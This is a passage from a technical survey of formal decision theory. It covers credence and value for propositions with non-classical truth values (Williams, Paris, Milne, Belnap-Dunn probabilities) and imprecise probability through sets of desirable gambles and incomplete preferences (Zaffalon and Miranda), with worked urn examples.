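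The two measures are more helpful when the contradictions lie between people. Broome considers a group whose members each satisfy Bolker's axioms, and whose collective ranking satisfies them too. The group is indifferent between two propositions when every member is, and prefers one if some members do and nobody prefers the other. If the tautology has value zero for everyone and the members' preferences are independent, which is a mild assumption, the group's Q must be a sum of the members' Qs with positive weights. But the group's values are a sum of individual values only if legal maps can bring everyone's probabilities into agreement, and Broome gives examples in which they cannot. He proves that everyone's probabilities must agree under two conditions. The first is that each person's values are unbounded in both directions. The second is that, for any level of value a person assigns to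 something, some proposition has that value for them while everyone else finds it exactly as good as the tautology.

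## Belief and value when propositions can be neither true nor false, or both

Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions, and in any fully described world each of them is either true or false. Some philosophers and logicians reject that assumption. There may be no fact about whether a colour swatch on the border of red and orange is red, and the sentence "This sentence is not true" seems to be true exactly when it is not. An agent that takes such views seriously can't follow classical probability theory, which requires full confidence in "The swatch is red or it is not red" and none in any contradiction. Williams showed in *Supposition and desire in a non-classical setting* (2010) that the agent can still have degrees of belief, learn, and value propositions, using formulas close to the classical ones.

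### Credence as expected truth value

Take a finite set of worlds. The agent gives each world w a weight c(w), and the weights sum to 1. A proposition q has a truth value |q|w at each world, which may be any number from 0 to 1. The agent's credence in q, or degree of belief, is the expected truth value:

b(q) = Σ c(w) × |q|w, summing over all worlds w.

If q is always simply true or false, this is the total weight of the worlds where q is true, which is its ordinary probability.

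A theory that allows a third status besides true and false must assign that status a number. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, proposes the degree of belief that an omniscient agent would have in a proposition with that status. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, and p is true in one, false in another and has the third status in the last. Suppose also that not-p has the third status whenever p does.

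| Reading of the third status | Truth value | Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false (a gap) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Half true | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both true and false (a glut) | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

On classical theory, the first and third agents are incoherent because a bookmaker could exploit them with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. *A note on the Dutch Book method* (Paris, 2001) extended this argument to non-classical logics. Suppose a bet on q with prize 1 pays the truth value of q. Then an agent that uses its credences as fair prices is safe from a Dutch book exactly when those credences are expected truth values.

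The reason is geometric. Each world has a list of truth values, which we can treat as a point in space, and the permitted credences are the weighted averages of these points. If the agent's credences lie outside that region, a flat surface separates them from it, and the surface's coefficients give the bookmaker a set of stakes that wins in every world. If they lie inside, the agent's expected gain from any set of bets at its own prices is zero, so it can't lose in every world.

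Paris also found axioms for the permitted credences, which Williams restates. They apply when the only truth values are 0 and 1, a conjunction has value 1 exactly when both its parts do, and a disjunction has value 0 exactly when both its parts do. The permitted credences are the functions that give logical truths 1 and logical falsehoods 0, never give A more credence than B when A entails B, and satisfy b(A) + b(B) = b(A or B) + b(A and B). A entails B if B's truth value is never lower than A's. With classical logic, these axioms yield classical probability.

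They do not cover supervaluationist logic, which counts a vague sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. If a swatch is borderline red, "The swatch is red or it is not red" is true although neither half is, so the equation for "or" and "and" fails. The permitted credences are instead Dempster-Shafer belief functions.

An agent that is unsure which logic is correct can include several kinds of worlds. Few general rules then constrain its credences, but its credences conditional on the classical worlds must still be classical probabilities.

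### Two ways to learn a proposition

Williams considers two ways of extending conditioning to a proposition p that can be partly true. One discards every world where p is less than fully true and rescales the remaining weights. The other multiplies the weight of each world by the truth value of p there, then divides by the sum of the results, which is b(p).

| | Truth value of p | Prior weight | After discarding | After scaling |
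|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| World 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| World 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Credence in p | | 1/2 | 1 | 5/6 |

Under scaling, the weights become 1/3, 1/6 and 0. Dividing by their sum, 1/2, gives 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the new credence in p is 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6. If p had only the truth values 0 and 1, both rules would multiply each weight by 0 or 1 before rescaling, which is conditioning.

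Discarding makes the agent certain of what it has learned, but it rules out a world where p has truth value 0.99999 just as it does one where p is false. In effect, the agent learns that p is fully true, which is a stronger claim than p.

Scaling has odd features of its own. If the agent learns p a second time, its credence rises from 5/6 to 9/10, whereas conditioning twice on the same proposition changes nothing the second time. And suppose the agent is certain that p is exactly half true. Scaling leaves its credence in p at 1/2 even after it learns p. By the usual definition, p is then independent of itself, so Williams warns that theories of evidence built on conditional probability need re-examination. (Discarding fares no better, since it leaves no worlds at all.)

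These features look less odd if we take the agent to have learned that someone asserted p. Suppose a speaker calls a swatch red with a probability equal to the truth value of "The swatch is red". Ordinary conditioning on the speaker's remark then gives the scaled weights, and a second, independent remark should raise the agent's credence further.

### A ratio formula with a different "and"

After scaling on p, the agent's credence in q is

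b(q | p) = Σ c(w) × |p|w × |q|w / b(p), summing over all worlds w.

To write this as a ratio of two credences, we need a proposition whose truth value in every world is the product of the truth values of p and q. Logicians call it the product conjunction, written p • q. With it,

b(q | p) = b(p • q) / b(p).

In the example, p • p has truth values 1, 1/4 and 0, so its credence is 5/12, and dividing by 1/2 gives 5/6 again.

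Many logics with intermediate truth values instead give "p and q" the lower of the two values, but the formula does not work with this conjunction. "p and not-p" would have truth values 0, 1/2 and 0, and so a credence of 1/6. The ratios would then give p a new credence of (1/2)/(1/2) = 1 and "p and not-p" a new credence of (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3. No assignment of weights to worlds produces both new credences, because an agent with credence 1 in p has ruled out every world where p is less than fully true, and the contradiction has truth value 0 in the remaining worlds.

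When the only truth values are 0 and 1, as in classical logic, supervaluationism and the gap and glut readings above, ordinary conjunction already multiplies truth values. A logic with only the values 0, 1/2 and 1 has no product conjunction, because p • p would need the value 1/4 when p has the value 1/2. Milne, in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions*, notes that a product conjunction requires infinitely many truth values if there are any besides 0 and 1. Even Jan Łukasiewicz's infinitely valued logic lacks this connective unless it is added to the language. Scaling works in all these logics, but in some of them the result cannot be written as a ratio of credences.

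### The Dutch book with partly called-off bets

A called-off bet on A given C goes ahead if C is true, and the bookmaker returns the stake if C is false. Williams supposes that when C is partly true, the bookmaker cancels the bet in proportion to how false C is. If A has truth value x, C has truth value y and the price is β, the buyer's net return is y(x − β). The argument also assumes that the agent's fair price β is its conditional credence in A given C.

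Let α be the agent's price for a bet on A • C, and γ its price for a bet on not-C, each with prize 1. The agent makes three trades.

| Trade | Net return |
|---|---|
| Sells a bet on A • C | α − xy |
| Buys the called-off bet on A given C | y(x − β) |
| Sells a bet on not-C with prize β | βγ − β(1 − y) |

The returns sum to α − β + βγ. Both truth values have dropped out, so the agent gains or loses the same amount in every world. If the sum is negative, this is a Dutch book, and if it is positive, the opposite trades make one. The agent is safe only if β = α/(1 − γ). When not-C has truth value 1 − y, γ equals 1 − b(C), and β must be b(A • C)/b(C), which is the ratio formula. (In logics where not-C behaves differently, Williams replaces the third bet with one that pays 1 − y directly.)

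Suppose an agent in the three-world example follows the discarding rule and sets its price for p given p at 1. Then α is 5/12, γ is 1/2 and β is 1, and the agent loses 1/12 in each of the three worlds.

This case for scaling depends entirely on how the bookmaker settles the bet. If the bookmaker cancels the bet unless C is fully true, the fair price is the credence that discarding gives, and the same agent is safe. Williams concedes that the argument only shifts the philosophical problem to whether his called-off bets have anything to do with belief under a supposition.

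Milne uses the same bets and traces the resulting formula to a 1968 article by Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory. He also considers bets that pay out according to some other conjunction of A and C. A Dutch book argument then supports a ratio formula with that conjunction, but only the product makes the conditional credences obey the axioms of probability. This rules out the lower-value conjunction but not discarding, which always produces expected truth values. The argument also does not directly concern learning, because the agent makes all three trades at one time. Williams reports that a Dutch book argument for bets made at different times establishes even less about propositions with intermediate truth values.

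Ordinary bets raise the same difficulty. In the earlier example, p is true, false or a gap in three equally likely worlds. If the bookmaker keeps the stake when there is a gap, the fair price is 1/3 for p and 1/3 for not-p. If the bookmaker returns the stake, each fair price is 1/2, so the two prices sum to 1. Williams therefore needs the payoff for each truth status to match the belief that an omniscient agent would have. Otherwise an agent could be right to have credence 1/2 in a half-true proposition and still lose money by betting at that price. He sketches several reasons why the two might have to match, without endorsing one.

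Milne shows that the payoffs matter even when the agent can state exact truth values. In a Łukasiewicz logic with finitely many values, for each value a sentence A can take, there is a sentence that is true if A has exactly that value and false otherwise. Credences in these sentences are classical probabilities. If bets pay in proportion to truth value, a Dutch book argument shows that the credence in A must equal the expected truth value these probabilities imply. But a bookmaker could pay some other increasing function of the truth value, and an agent's credence in A might then be below 0.6 even though A has a truth value above 0.6 in every world. Milne calls such credences distorted. Proportional payoffs are simpler, but that doesn't prove that an agent who prefers another scheme is irrational.

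### Jeffrey's equation generalised

To add values, let v(w) measure how much the agent would like world w to be the actual one. The value of a proposition is then the average value of the worlds after scaling:

V(p) = Σ b(w | p) × v(w), where b(w | p) = c(w) × |p|w / b(p).

To generalise Jeffrey's equation, let a partition be a set of propositions whose truth values sum to 1 in every world. Multiplying the weight c(w) × |p|w by that sum leaves it unchanged but splits it into one piece, c(w) × |p|w × |q|w, for each member q of the partition. Dividing by b(p) gives

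b(w | p) = Σ b(q | p) × b(w | p • q), summing over the members q.

If we multiply both sides by v(w) and sum over worlds, we get

V(p) = Σ b(q | p) × V(p • q), summing over the members q.

With classical truth values, this is Jeffrey's original equation. Suppose the three worlds in the learning example have values 6, 3 and 0. Scaling gives p the value (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 3) = 5. The partition of p and not-p also gives 5, since p • p has value 5.4, p • not-p has value 3, and (5/6 × 5.4) + (1/6 × 3) = 5. Under the discarding rule, p would have value 6, so the choice of update rule affects the agent's desires as well as its beliefs.

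How a theory treats truth-value gaps also affects how much a possible future is worth. Suppose you care only about whether you receive some great benefit, and in one possible future it is indeterminate whether you are the person who receives it. If the indeterminate claim has truth value 0, that future is worth nothing to you; if it has truth value 1/2, the future is worth half as much as one in which you definitely benefit. Williams suggests testing rival theories of indeterminacy by our reactions to such cases.

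Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, considers what attitude indeterminacy requires in cases of personal identity, and shows that no single answer suits every subject matter. If indeterminacy requires us to reject both p and not-p, then anyone who thinks the future is indeterminate must reject both "The spinning coin will land heads" and its negation, though most of us give each about even odds. If it instead requires middling confidence, we must be fairly open to the idea that red stops exactly between two shades we can't tell apart, which seems absurd.

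### What is missing on the side of preference

The 2010 paper derives values from numbers already attached to worlds, and Williams leaves preference axioms for another occasion. His 2013 chapter shows that Bolker's axioms can't be kept unchanged in this setting. Suppose, on a supervaluationist view, that A is true in one world, false in a second and neither in a third, and that the worlds are equally likely and have values 1, 0 and 5 respectively. Then A has value 1 and not-A has value 0, but "A or not-A" is true in all three worlds and has value 2, more than either part, which violates the averaging axiom. (This example replaces the chapter's own, which contains a numerical slip.) The excess comes from the third world, where the disjunction is true but neither part is. Williams points out that averaging still holds when the truth values of the two parts add up to that of the disjunction.

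We therefore know which truth values recover Jeffrey's theory, but not which preferences would show that an agent's propositions have those truth values. A theorem like Bolker's would also share its uniqueness problem. The value of p is still a ratio of two sums over worlds, one weighted by v, so the linear maps that mix probability and value again preserve the ranking.

Williams also worries that two theorists might agree on the agent's weights and values for worlds but disagree about the truth value of a borderline claim. They would then ascribe different beliefs to the agent, and if the weights and values for worlds determine which actions are rational, nothing the agent did could show which theorist was right.

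Every proposition with positive credence has an exact value, so the agent can compare any two of them, however many truth-value gaps they contain. The framework therefore does not represent incomplete preferences.

### Gaps and gluts in the evidence

Many logicians locate gaps and gluts in an agent's information, without supposing that the world contains them. Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn developed a four-valued logic for this purpose, in which a body of information may support p, support not-p, support both or support neither. In this logic, a contradiction about p does not entail every other proposition. Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad (2020), in *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts*, put an ordinary probability measure over such states of information. For each proposition, the total probability then divides into pure belief, pure disbelief, conflict and uncertainty.

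The credence in p is pure belief plus conflict, and the credence in not-p is pure disbelief plus conflict, so their sum is 1 + conflict − uncertainty. The credences can therefore sum to 1 even when the agent's information isn't classical, for example when conflict and uncertainty are both 0.2. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) represents the two credences as the coordinates of a point in a square, with the four truth values at its corners.

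Klein and colleagues prove that three axioms characterise these credences: every credence lies between 0 and 1, no proposition has a higher credence than one it entails in Belnap–Dunn logic, and b(A) + b(B) = b(A or B) + b(A and B). The axioms allow an agent to have credence 1/2 in every proposition, as it would if it gave half its weight to a state that supports every proposition and half to a state that supports none.

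This framework can also represent the inconsistent urn agent, whose credences are 1/3 in red, 1/3 in black and 1/2 in yellow. The representation assigns weight 1/6 to a state in which one witness reports red and another yellow, 1/6 to a report of red alone, and 1/3 each to reports of black alone and yellow alone. These weights yield the agent's credences. Buying a bet on each colour at those prices no longer guarantees a loss, because two of the bets pay in the conflicting state. But they both pay only if the bookmaker pays on every colour that a witness reported. If the bookmaker looks at the ball and pays only on its actual colour, the agent will lose 1/6 as before.

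There are more cases of learning than in classical logic, because evidence for not-p differs from a lack of evidence for p. An agent might, for example, assign 0.4 to pure belief in p and 0.2 each to pure disbelief, conflict and uncertainty.

| What the agent learns | New credence in p | New credence in not-p |
|---|---|---|
| There is support for p | 1 | 1/3 |
| There is no support for p | 0 | 1/2 |
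| There is support for not-p | 1/2 | 1 |
| There is support for p and none for not-p | 1 | 0 |

The first update uses the ratio b(p and q)/b(p). Both of Williams's rules agree with it, since each state either supports p or does not. Klein and colleagues also generalise Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, which changes the credence in p to a value other than 0 or 1, and show that their version agrees with the classical rule when the starting credences are classical. Dunn's earlier four-valued theory could not support any of these updates because it fixed the credence in a conjunction from the credences in its parts. This made all propositions independent, so learning one could never change the agent's credence in another.

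Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello (2026), in *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities*, add an operator that marks the information about a proposition as reliable. For a marked proposition p, "p or not-p" holds and a contradiction again entails everything. An agent certain of the mark must therefore have credences in p and not-p that sum to 1, and can recover classical probability one proposition at a time. Their example is a mathematical conjecture. A mathematician may have no idea whether it is true and still be sure that it is either true or false but not both, while her evidence on other matters remains patchy or contradictory.

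## Sets of desirable gambles: beliefs and values in one object

Every framework so far gives the agent an exact degree of belief in each proposition it considers, so none can describe an agent that declines to rank a bet on red against a bet on black. We can describe such an agent by starting with something simpler than probability, the set of gambles it would prefer to no change, called its desirable gambles. Four axioms govern this set, and we can derive from it the agent's probabilities, where it has any, and how it learns. If the gambles pay in prizes, the set also represents the agent's values.

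The idea goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who treated an expected value as the single price at which someone would either buy or sell a gamble. In 1961 Cedric Smith suggested letting the buying and selling prices differ. Peter Williams (not the Williams of the previous section) made this precise in 1975 by asking only which gambles an agent accepts, and Peter Walley based his 1991 theory of imprecise probability on Williams's work.

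### Coherence and deduction

Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, state the axioms as follows. A set of desirable gambles is coherent if and only if:

- it contains every positive gamble, meaning one that loses in no state and gains in at least one;
- it does not contain the zero gamble, which changes nothing;
- whenever it contains f, it contains every positive multiple of f;
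- whenever it contains f and g, it contains f + g.

Such a set is a convex cone that excludes the origin. The last two axioms also work as rules of inference. We take the gambles an agent says it accepts, together with all positive gambles, and form every sum of positive multiples of them. This gives the natural extension of what the agent said, which contains every gamble the agent has committed itself to accepting.

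Take an agent that knows only that a third of the balls in Ellsberg's urn are red. It will buy a bet that pays 1 on red at any price below 1/3, and sell one at any price above 1/3. Buying at 0.3 is the gamble (0.7, −0.3, −0.3), with the states in the order red, black, yellow. Three such purchases make (2.1, −0.9, −0.9), and adding the positive gamble (0.9, 0, 0.9) gives (3, −0.9, 0). So the agent must accept that gamble too, though nobody asked about it. In general, its natural extension contains (r, b, y) exactly when the gamble is positive or

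r + 2 × min(b, y) > 0.

The formula uses the smaller of b and y because all 60 of the other balls may have the less profitable colour.

Zaffalon and Miranda compare this to logic. Positive gambles correspond to tautologies, a coherent set corresponds to a consistent theory, and the natural extension corresponds to the deductive closure of a set of sentences. *Irrelevant and independent natural extension for sets of desirable gambles* (2014) explains that the intersection of coherent sets is coherent, so if any coherent set contains the agent's assessments, the natural extension is the smallest such set. When the assessments have a finite description, a computer can store the extension as a finite list of extreme rays.

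The analogy extends to contradictions. The inconsistent urn agent of the first section makes three purchases that add up to a loss of 1/6 in every state. It must therefore accept any multiple of that loss, and hence every gamble, because any gamble is a large sure loss plus a positive gamble. The theory can detect contradictory attitudes but can't usefully represent them.

### Buying and selling prices

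The lower expectation of a gamble f is the least upper bound of the prices the agent would pay for it, that is, of the numbers μ for which f − μ is desirable. The upper expectation is the greatest lower bound of the prices at which the agent would sell f. In the urn, the lower expectation of (r, b, y) is r/3 + (2/3) × min(b, y), and the upper expectation is r/3 + (2/3) × max(b, y).

| Bet paying 1 if the ball is | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
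|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 2/3 |
| yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| red or black | 1/3 | 1 |

Lower expectations need not be additive. This agent would pay nothing for a bet on black alone or yellow alone, but almost 2/3 for the two together. Three properties characterise lower expectations: the lower expectation of a gamble is never below its worst payoff, it scales with the stakes, and for a sum of gambles it is at least the sum of their lower expectations.

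If the two prices coincide for every gamble, the third property becomes an equality. The common price is then an ordinary expected value, and the probability of an event is the price of a bet that pays 1 on it. Otherwise the prices describe a set of priors, which contains every probability function under which each gamble's expected value is at least its lower expectation. A gamble's lower expectation is its smallest expected value over this set. For the urn agent, the set contains every function that assigns probability 1/3 to red, some number t between 0 and 2/3 to black, and the rest to yellow.

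An agent prefers f to g if it would give up g to get f, which means that f − g is desirable. Exchanging a bet on black for one on red is the gamble (1, −1, 0), and the test gives 1 − 2 = −1. The reverse exchange also gives −1. The agent therefore ranks neither bet above the other. (The set does not separate gambles the agent rejects from those it has no view on, which would take explicit statements of rejection.)

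### Conditioning as keeping called-off gambles

When the agent learns that an event E has occurred, it keeps exactly those desirable gambles that are zero outside E, which amount to gambles that are called off unless E occurs. This rule does not use probability, but we can derive Bayes' rule from it.

Suppose the agent has a single prior P with P(E) > 0, and accepts a gamble if it is positive or has positive expected value. Buying f at price μ, with the purchase called off outside E, has the expected value

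Σ P(s) × (f(s) − μ), summing over the states in E.

The called-off purchase has positive expected value exactly when μ is less than Σ P(s)f(s) / P(E), where the sum is over states s in E. If f pays 1 on an event A and nothing otherwise, the highest price is P(A and E)/P(E), the ratio formula. With a set of priors, the purchase must have positive expected value under every prior. The highest price is then the lowest conditional expectation obtained by applying Bayes' rule to each prior, provided E has positive lower probability.

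To condition on "not yellow", the urn agent keeps only the gambles of the form (r, b, 0). Buying a bet on red at price μ is the gamble (1 − μ, −μ, 0), which passes the test when 1 − μ > 2μ, so the lower probability of red is 1/3. Selling the bet at μ is (μ − 1, μ, 0), which the agent accepts only once μ reaches 1, so the upper probability is 1. The same calculation for black gives a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. Conditioning each prior separately gives the same ranges, since the new probability of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + t), which falls from 1 to 1/3 as t rises from 0 to 2/3.

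| | Before the news | After "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | exactly 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 |

The news makes the agent less precise about red, because it had no firm view of how many balls the news would rule out.

The rule also satisfies dynamic consistency, as defined in the first section. If two gambles agree outside E, their difference is zero there, so the agent finds that difference desirable after learning E if and only if it did before. However, an agent that updates in the same way but ranks all gambles by their lower expectations can contradict its earlier plans.

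Now suppose someone also tosses a coin, which is fair and independent of the colour under every prior in the agent's set. The agent learns that the ball is black. One prior gave black probability zero, so under that prior every gamble that is called off unless the ball is black has expected value zero. None of these gambles therefore has positive expected value under every prior. The only ones still desirable are the positive gambles, which are desirable whatever the priors. As a result, the probability of heads, which was 1/2 before, now ranges from 0 to 1.

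Sets of priors have this limitation, but coherent sets of gambles in general do not. The agent could have accepted, from the start, bets on heads at any price below 1/2 and sales at any price above it, all called off unless the ball is black. Adding these gambles keeps the set coherent and leaves the coin fair after the agent learns that the ball is black. They lie on the border of the cone, where the lower expectation is zero and a set of priors doesn't determine which gambles the agent accepts. Zaffalon and Miranda point out that the border can also represent differences that no probabilities express. For example, two agents may both think a coin is fair, while only the second also accepts gambles that lose some amount on heads and win the same amount on tails. All their prices agree, including conditional ones, but the second agent behaves as though tails were more probable by an infinitesimal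 amount.

We have to exclude such cases to represent an agent by a set of priors alone. Zaffalon and Miranda call a set strictly desirable if each of its gambles, apart from the positive ones, remains desirable after we subtract some small sure amount. Strictly desirable sets correspond one to one with closed convex sets of priors.

### From preferences among acts to gambles

So far the theory has taken utility as given and expressed payoffs in it. *Axiomatising Incomplete Preferences through Sets of Desirable Gambles* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2017) instead starts with preferences among Anscombe and Aumann's acts, which give a lottery over prizes in each state. The preferences must be transitive, never rank an act above itself, and satisfy independence, but they need not be complete.

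Suppose the possible prizes are nothing, a book and a trip. Act p gives the trip if the ball is red and nothing otherwise, and act q gives the book whatever happens. Subtracting q's chances from p's gives the following table.

| State | Nothing | Book | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Black | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Yellow | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Independence implies that the agent's preference between two acts p and q depends only on the direction of the difference p − q. If another pair of acts differs by half as much in every cell, the agent must rank that pair the same way. We can therefore replace the preference relation with the set of all positive multiples of the differences p − q where the agent prefers p to q. This set is a convex cone without the origin, and it contains the same information as the preferences.

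Each row sums to zero, because a higher chance of one prize means a lower chance of others. We can therefore delete the "nothing" column without losing information. Now assume that getting nothing for certain is worse than every other act. Then moving some chance from "nothing" to any other prize, in any state, is an improvement. With the "nothing" column deleted, the table for such a move has no negative entries. The cone therefore contains all the positive gambles on pairs of a state and a prize, which is the first coherence axiom. Zaffalon and Miranda prove that coherent preferences with a worst outcome correspond one to one with coherent sets of desirable gambles on states times prizes.

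They suggest reading the entries as lottery tickets. An entry of +1 for the trip in the red row means the agent gains a ticket for the trip if the ball is red. Rows and columns still play different roles, because the ball being red is an event and a prize is not. The agent can learn only about states, and learning about them may change its values as well as its beliefs.

Requiring a worst outcome is a substantive assumption. If the agent's preferences lack one, we can always add it in a minimal way, but the enlarged set is strictly desirable only if the agent had no preferences to begin with. An agent that would swap a book ticket for a trip ticket has not said how much either is worth compared with nothing, so it has not agreed to pay any fee for the swap, however small. Adding such fees would make the set strictly desirable, but there is no minimal way to add them.

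We can separate beliefs from values by looking at two parts of the cone. The marginal part contains the gambles that, within each state, pay the same number of tickets for every prize, so whether the agent accepts them depends only on how likely it thinks the states are. The conditional part for a state contains the gambles that are zero in all other states, so whether the agent accepts them depends only on how it compares prizes in that state.

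### Recovering expected utility

The Archimedean condition lets a set of numerical functions represent the cone. Its usual form requires every desirable gamble to have positive lower expectation. Zaffalon and Miranda show that this excludes an agent with no opinions at all, except in the trivial case of one state and two outcomes. Such an agent would accept a ticket that wins a book on black, since it might win and cannot lose, but it can't rule out that black has probability zero. Zaffalon and Miranda therefore exempt preferences that hold only because one act gives at least as good a chance of every prize except the worst. If the agent prefers p to q for any other reason, the weakened condition requires it to still prefer p to q when a small enough chance of the worst outcome is mixed into p. The preferences meet this condition exactly when the set of gambles is strictly desirable. They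 are then represented by a closed convex set of functions Π(s, x), each giving non-negative weights that sum to 1 over states and prizes.

Completeness reduces the set to one function, but it needs careful wording. The obvious version requires the agent to accept either f or −f for every f other than zero. An agent that thinks a coin is fair would then have to accept either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and neither survives the subtraction of a small sure amount, so the set would not be strictly desirable. The version that fits the Archimedean condition requires the agent to accept ε − f, for every positive ε, whenever it does not accept f. Buying and selling prices then coincide, and a single function Π remains. We can factor it as

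Π(s, x) = Π(s) × Π(x | s).

Zaffalon and Miranda interpret Π(s) as the probability of state s and Π(x | s) as the utility of prize x in that state. In each state, the worst prize has utility 0 and the utilities of the other prizes sum to 1.

State independence requires Π(x | s) to be the same in every state. In the language of probability, states and prizes are then stochastically independent. Writing Π(x) as u(x) and summing over the table of differences, the agent prefers p to q when

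Σ Π(s) × u(x) × [p(s, x) − q(s, x)] > 0, summing over all states and prizes.

This is Anscombe and Aumann's expected utility comparison. If each colour has probability 1/3, and the book has utility 0.2 and the trip 0.8, then act p has expected utility 0.8/3, or about 0.27, and q has 0.2. Conditioning on states then works as before, with a single prior.

The factoring does not resolve Karni's objection that choices cannot reveal whether a prize has the same utility in every state. The rival description from the first section, which gives red probability 1/2 and halves the utilities in that state, yields the same Π, so the marginal for red is still 1/3. Π(s) is the agent's probability only if we adopt the convention that the prizes' utilities sum to the same total in every state.

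### Sets of probability-utility pairs

If preferences remain incomplete, many probabilities can be combined with many utilities in several ways. Bewley's model has a set of priors but one utility function, so the agent can compare any two prizes but not every pair of bets. In 1995, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane allowed both the probability and the utility to vary, and Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni gave another set of axioms in 2013.

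| Representation | Beliefs | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Bewley | A set of priors | One utility function |
| Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane | A prior in each probability-utility pair | A utility function in each pair, which may depend slightly on the state |
| Galaabaatar and Karni, general form | A separate set of priors for each utility function | A set of utility functions |
| Galaabaatar and Karni, with further axioms | One set of priors | One set of utility functions, each combined with every prior |
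| Zaffalon and Miranda | The marginal part of a cone | The conditional parts of the same cone |

In all but the last, the agent strictly prefers one act to another only when the first has higher expected utility under every pair in the representation.

Seidenfeld and his colleagues allow the set of pairs to exclude boundary points. In one of their examples, the worst prize has utility 0, the best has utility 1, and a third may have any utility strictly between them. The agent prefers the third prize to the worst, but does not prefer the third prize to any lottery that gives the best prize with positive probability and the worst otherwise, because the third prize's utility might be lower than the lottery's. This violates the usual Archimedean condition, so Seidenfeld and his colleagues replace that condition with one about limits of preferences. A cone of gambles can represent the example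 directly. Zaffalon and Miranda find their own mathematics simpler, but they leave open whether either approach can express everything the other can. Their approach allows infinitely many states but only finitely many prizes, while Seidenfeld and his colleagues allow countably many prizes.

Galaabaatar and Karni use finite sets of states and prizes, and assume a best act as well as a worst one. One of their axioms for separating beliefs from values is a dominance condition. If the agent prefers an act to each of the lotteries a second act might yield, it must prefer the first act to the second. Zaffalon and Miranda prove that this axiom and a companion axiom together amount to strong independence, a standard notion for sets of priors. The agent's lower expectation is then the minimum over all products of one of its priors with one of its utility functions.

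Zaffalon and Miranda also propose a weaker kind of state independence, in which the agent may use a different utility function from its set in each state. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed and the agent cannot say whether it prefers a book or a trip. One act gives the trip on heads and the book on tails, and another gives the book on heads and the trip on tails. Under strong independence, the same utility function applies in both states, so the two acts are equally good, and slightly raising the chance of each prize in one act makes the agent prefer it. Under the weaker notion, the book might be better on heads and the trip better on tails, so the acts remain unranked even after that improvement. Zaffalon and Miranda consider the weaker notion more realistic. Strong independence seems to better describe an agent whose taste is fixed but unclear, because the coin has nothing to do with which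 prize the agent prefers.

### Choosing when options are unranked

An agent whose preference relation has gaps needs a further rule for choosing between options. One common rule, maximality, lets it choose any option to which it prefers no other available option. E-admissibility, a rule due to the philosopher Isaac Levi, lets it choose an option only if some single prior in its set makes that option at least as good as all the others.

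Maximality and E-admissibility disagree in the urn example. Suppose the options are a bet on black, a bet on yellow and a sure 0.3. The bets have expected values t and 2/3 − t. Neither bet is better than 0.3 under every prior, so maximality permits the sure amount. But under each prior, at least one of the bets has an expected value of at least 1/3, so no prior makes the sure amount best, and E-admissibility forbids it. If the agent may also toss a fair coin to decide between the two bets, the toss has expected value 1/3 under every prior, so maximality also forbids the sure amount. In general, the two rules agree if the agent can randomise freely over finitely many options and its set of priors is closed and convex.

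E-admissibility permits the sure 0.3 against either bet alone, but not against both. The agent's choices therefore depend on the menu in a way that no pairwise ranking can reproduce. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, defends this kind of dependence, arguing that rational choice under ambiguity aims at robustness, which depends on context, and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions on choices from different menus.

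### Does incompleteness lead to losses?

An agent that accepts only desirable gambles is safe from a Dutch book, because the sum of any finite number of them is also desirable and no coherent set contains a gamble that can only lose. The agent can still be exposed to a sure loss when it chooses among options it does not rank.

Suppose the urn agent holds a bet on red with a bonus of 0.01 in every state. Someone offers to exchange it for a bet on black, and later to exchange that for a bet on red without the bonus. If the agent considers each exchange separately, either rule allows it to accept both, which leaves it 0.01 poorer whatever colour is drawn. No single prior supports both exchanges, because the first requires black to have a probability of at least 1/3 + 0.01 and the second requires at most 1/3.

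The agent can avoid this loss without completing its preferences. One way is to exchange what it has only for something it prefers, a form of inertia that Bewley adopted. Another, if it foresees both offers, is to apply maximality to whole plans. This rules out making both exchanges, because the agent would end up with the plain bet on red and it prefers the bet it already has.

Inertia can also make an agent miss a sure gain. Suppose the urn agent can first buy a bet on black for 0.3 and then sell one for 0.4. It finds neither transaction desirable, since a bet on black may be worth anything from 0 to 2/3. If it declines both, it misses a sure gain of 0.1. An agent with a single prior would accept at least one of them, and an agent that gives black probability 1/3 would accept both. The urn agent would accept both offers if it considered them together, because their sum is a positive gamble.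 Coherence protects it from sure losses among the gambles it accepts, but does not ensure that it takes every sure gain available from a series of offers.

### Utility that is not linear

The last two coherence axioms assume that the value of a gamble grows in proportion to its stakes. This is implausible if payoffs are in money, because someone may risk losing 1 dollar to win 3 on the toss of a coin but refuse to risk their house at the same odds. Zaffalon and Miranda's gambles avoid this by paying in lottery tickets. A thousand tickets for 1 dollar need not be worth the same as one ticket for 1,000 dollars, so utility can be any function of money, though it remains linear in the number of tickets.

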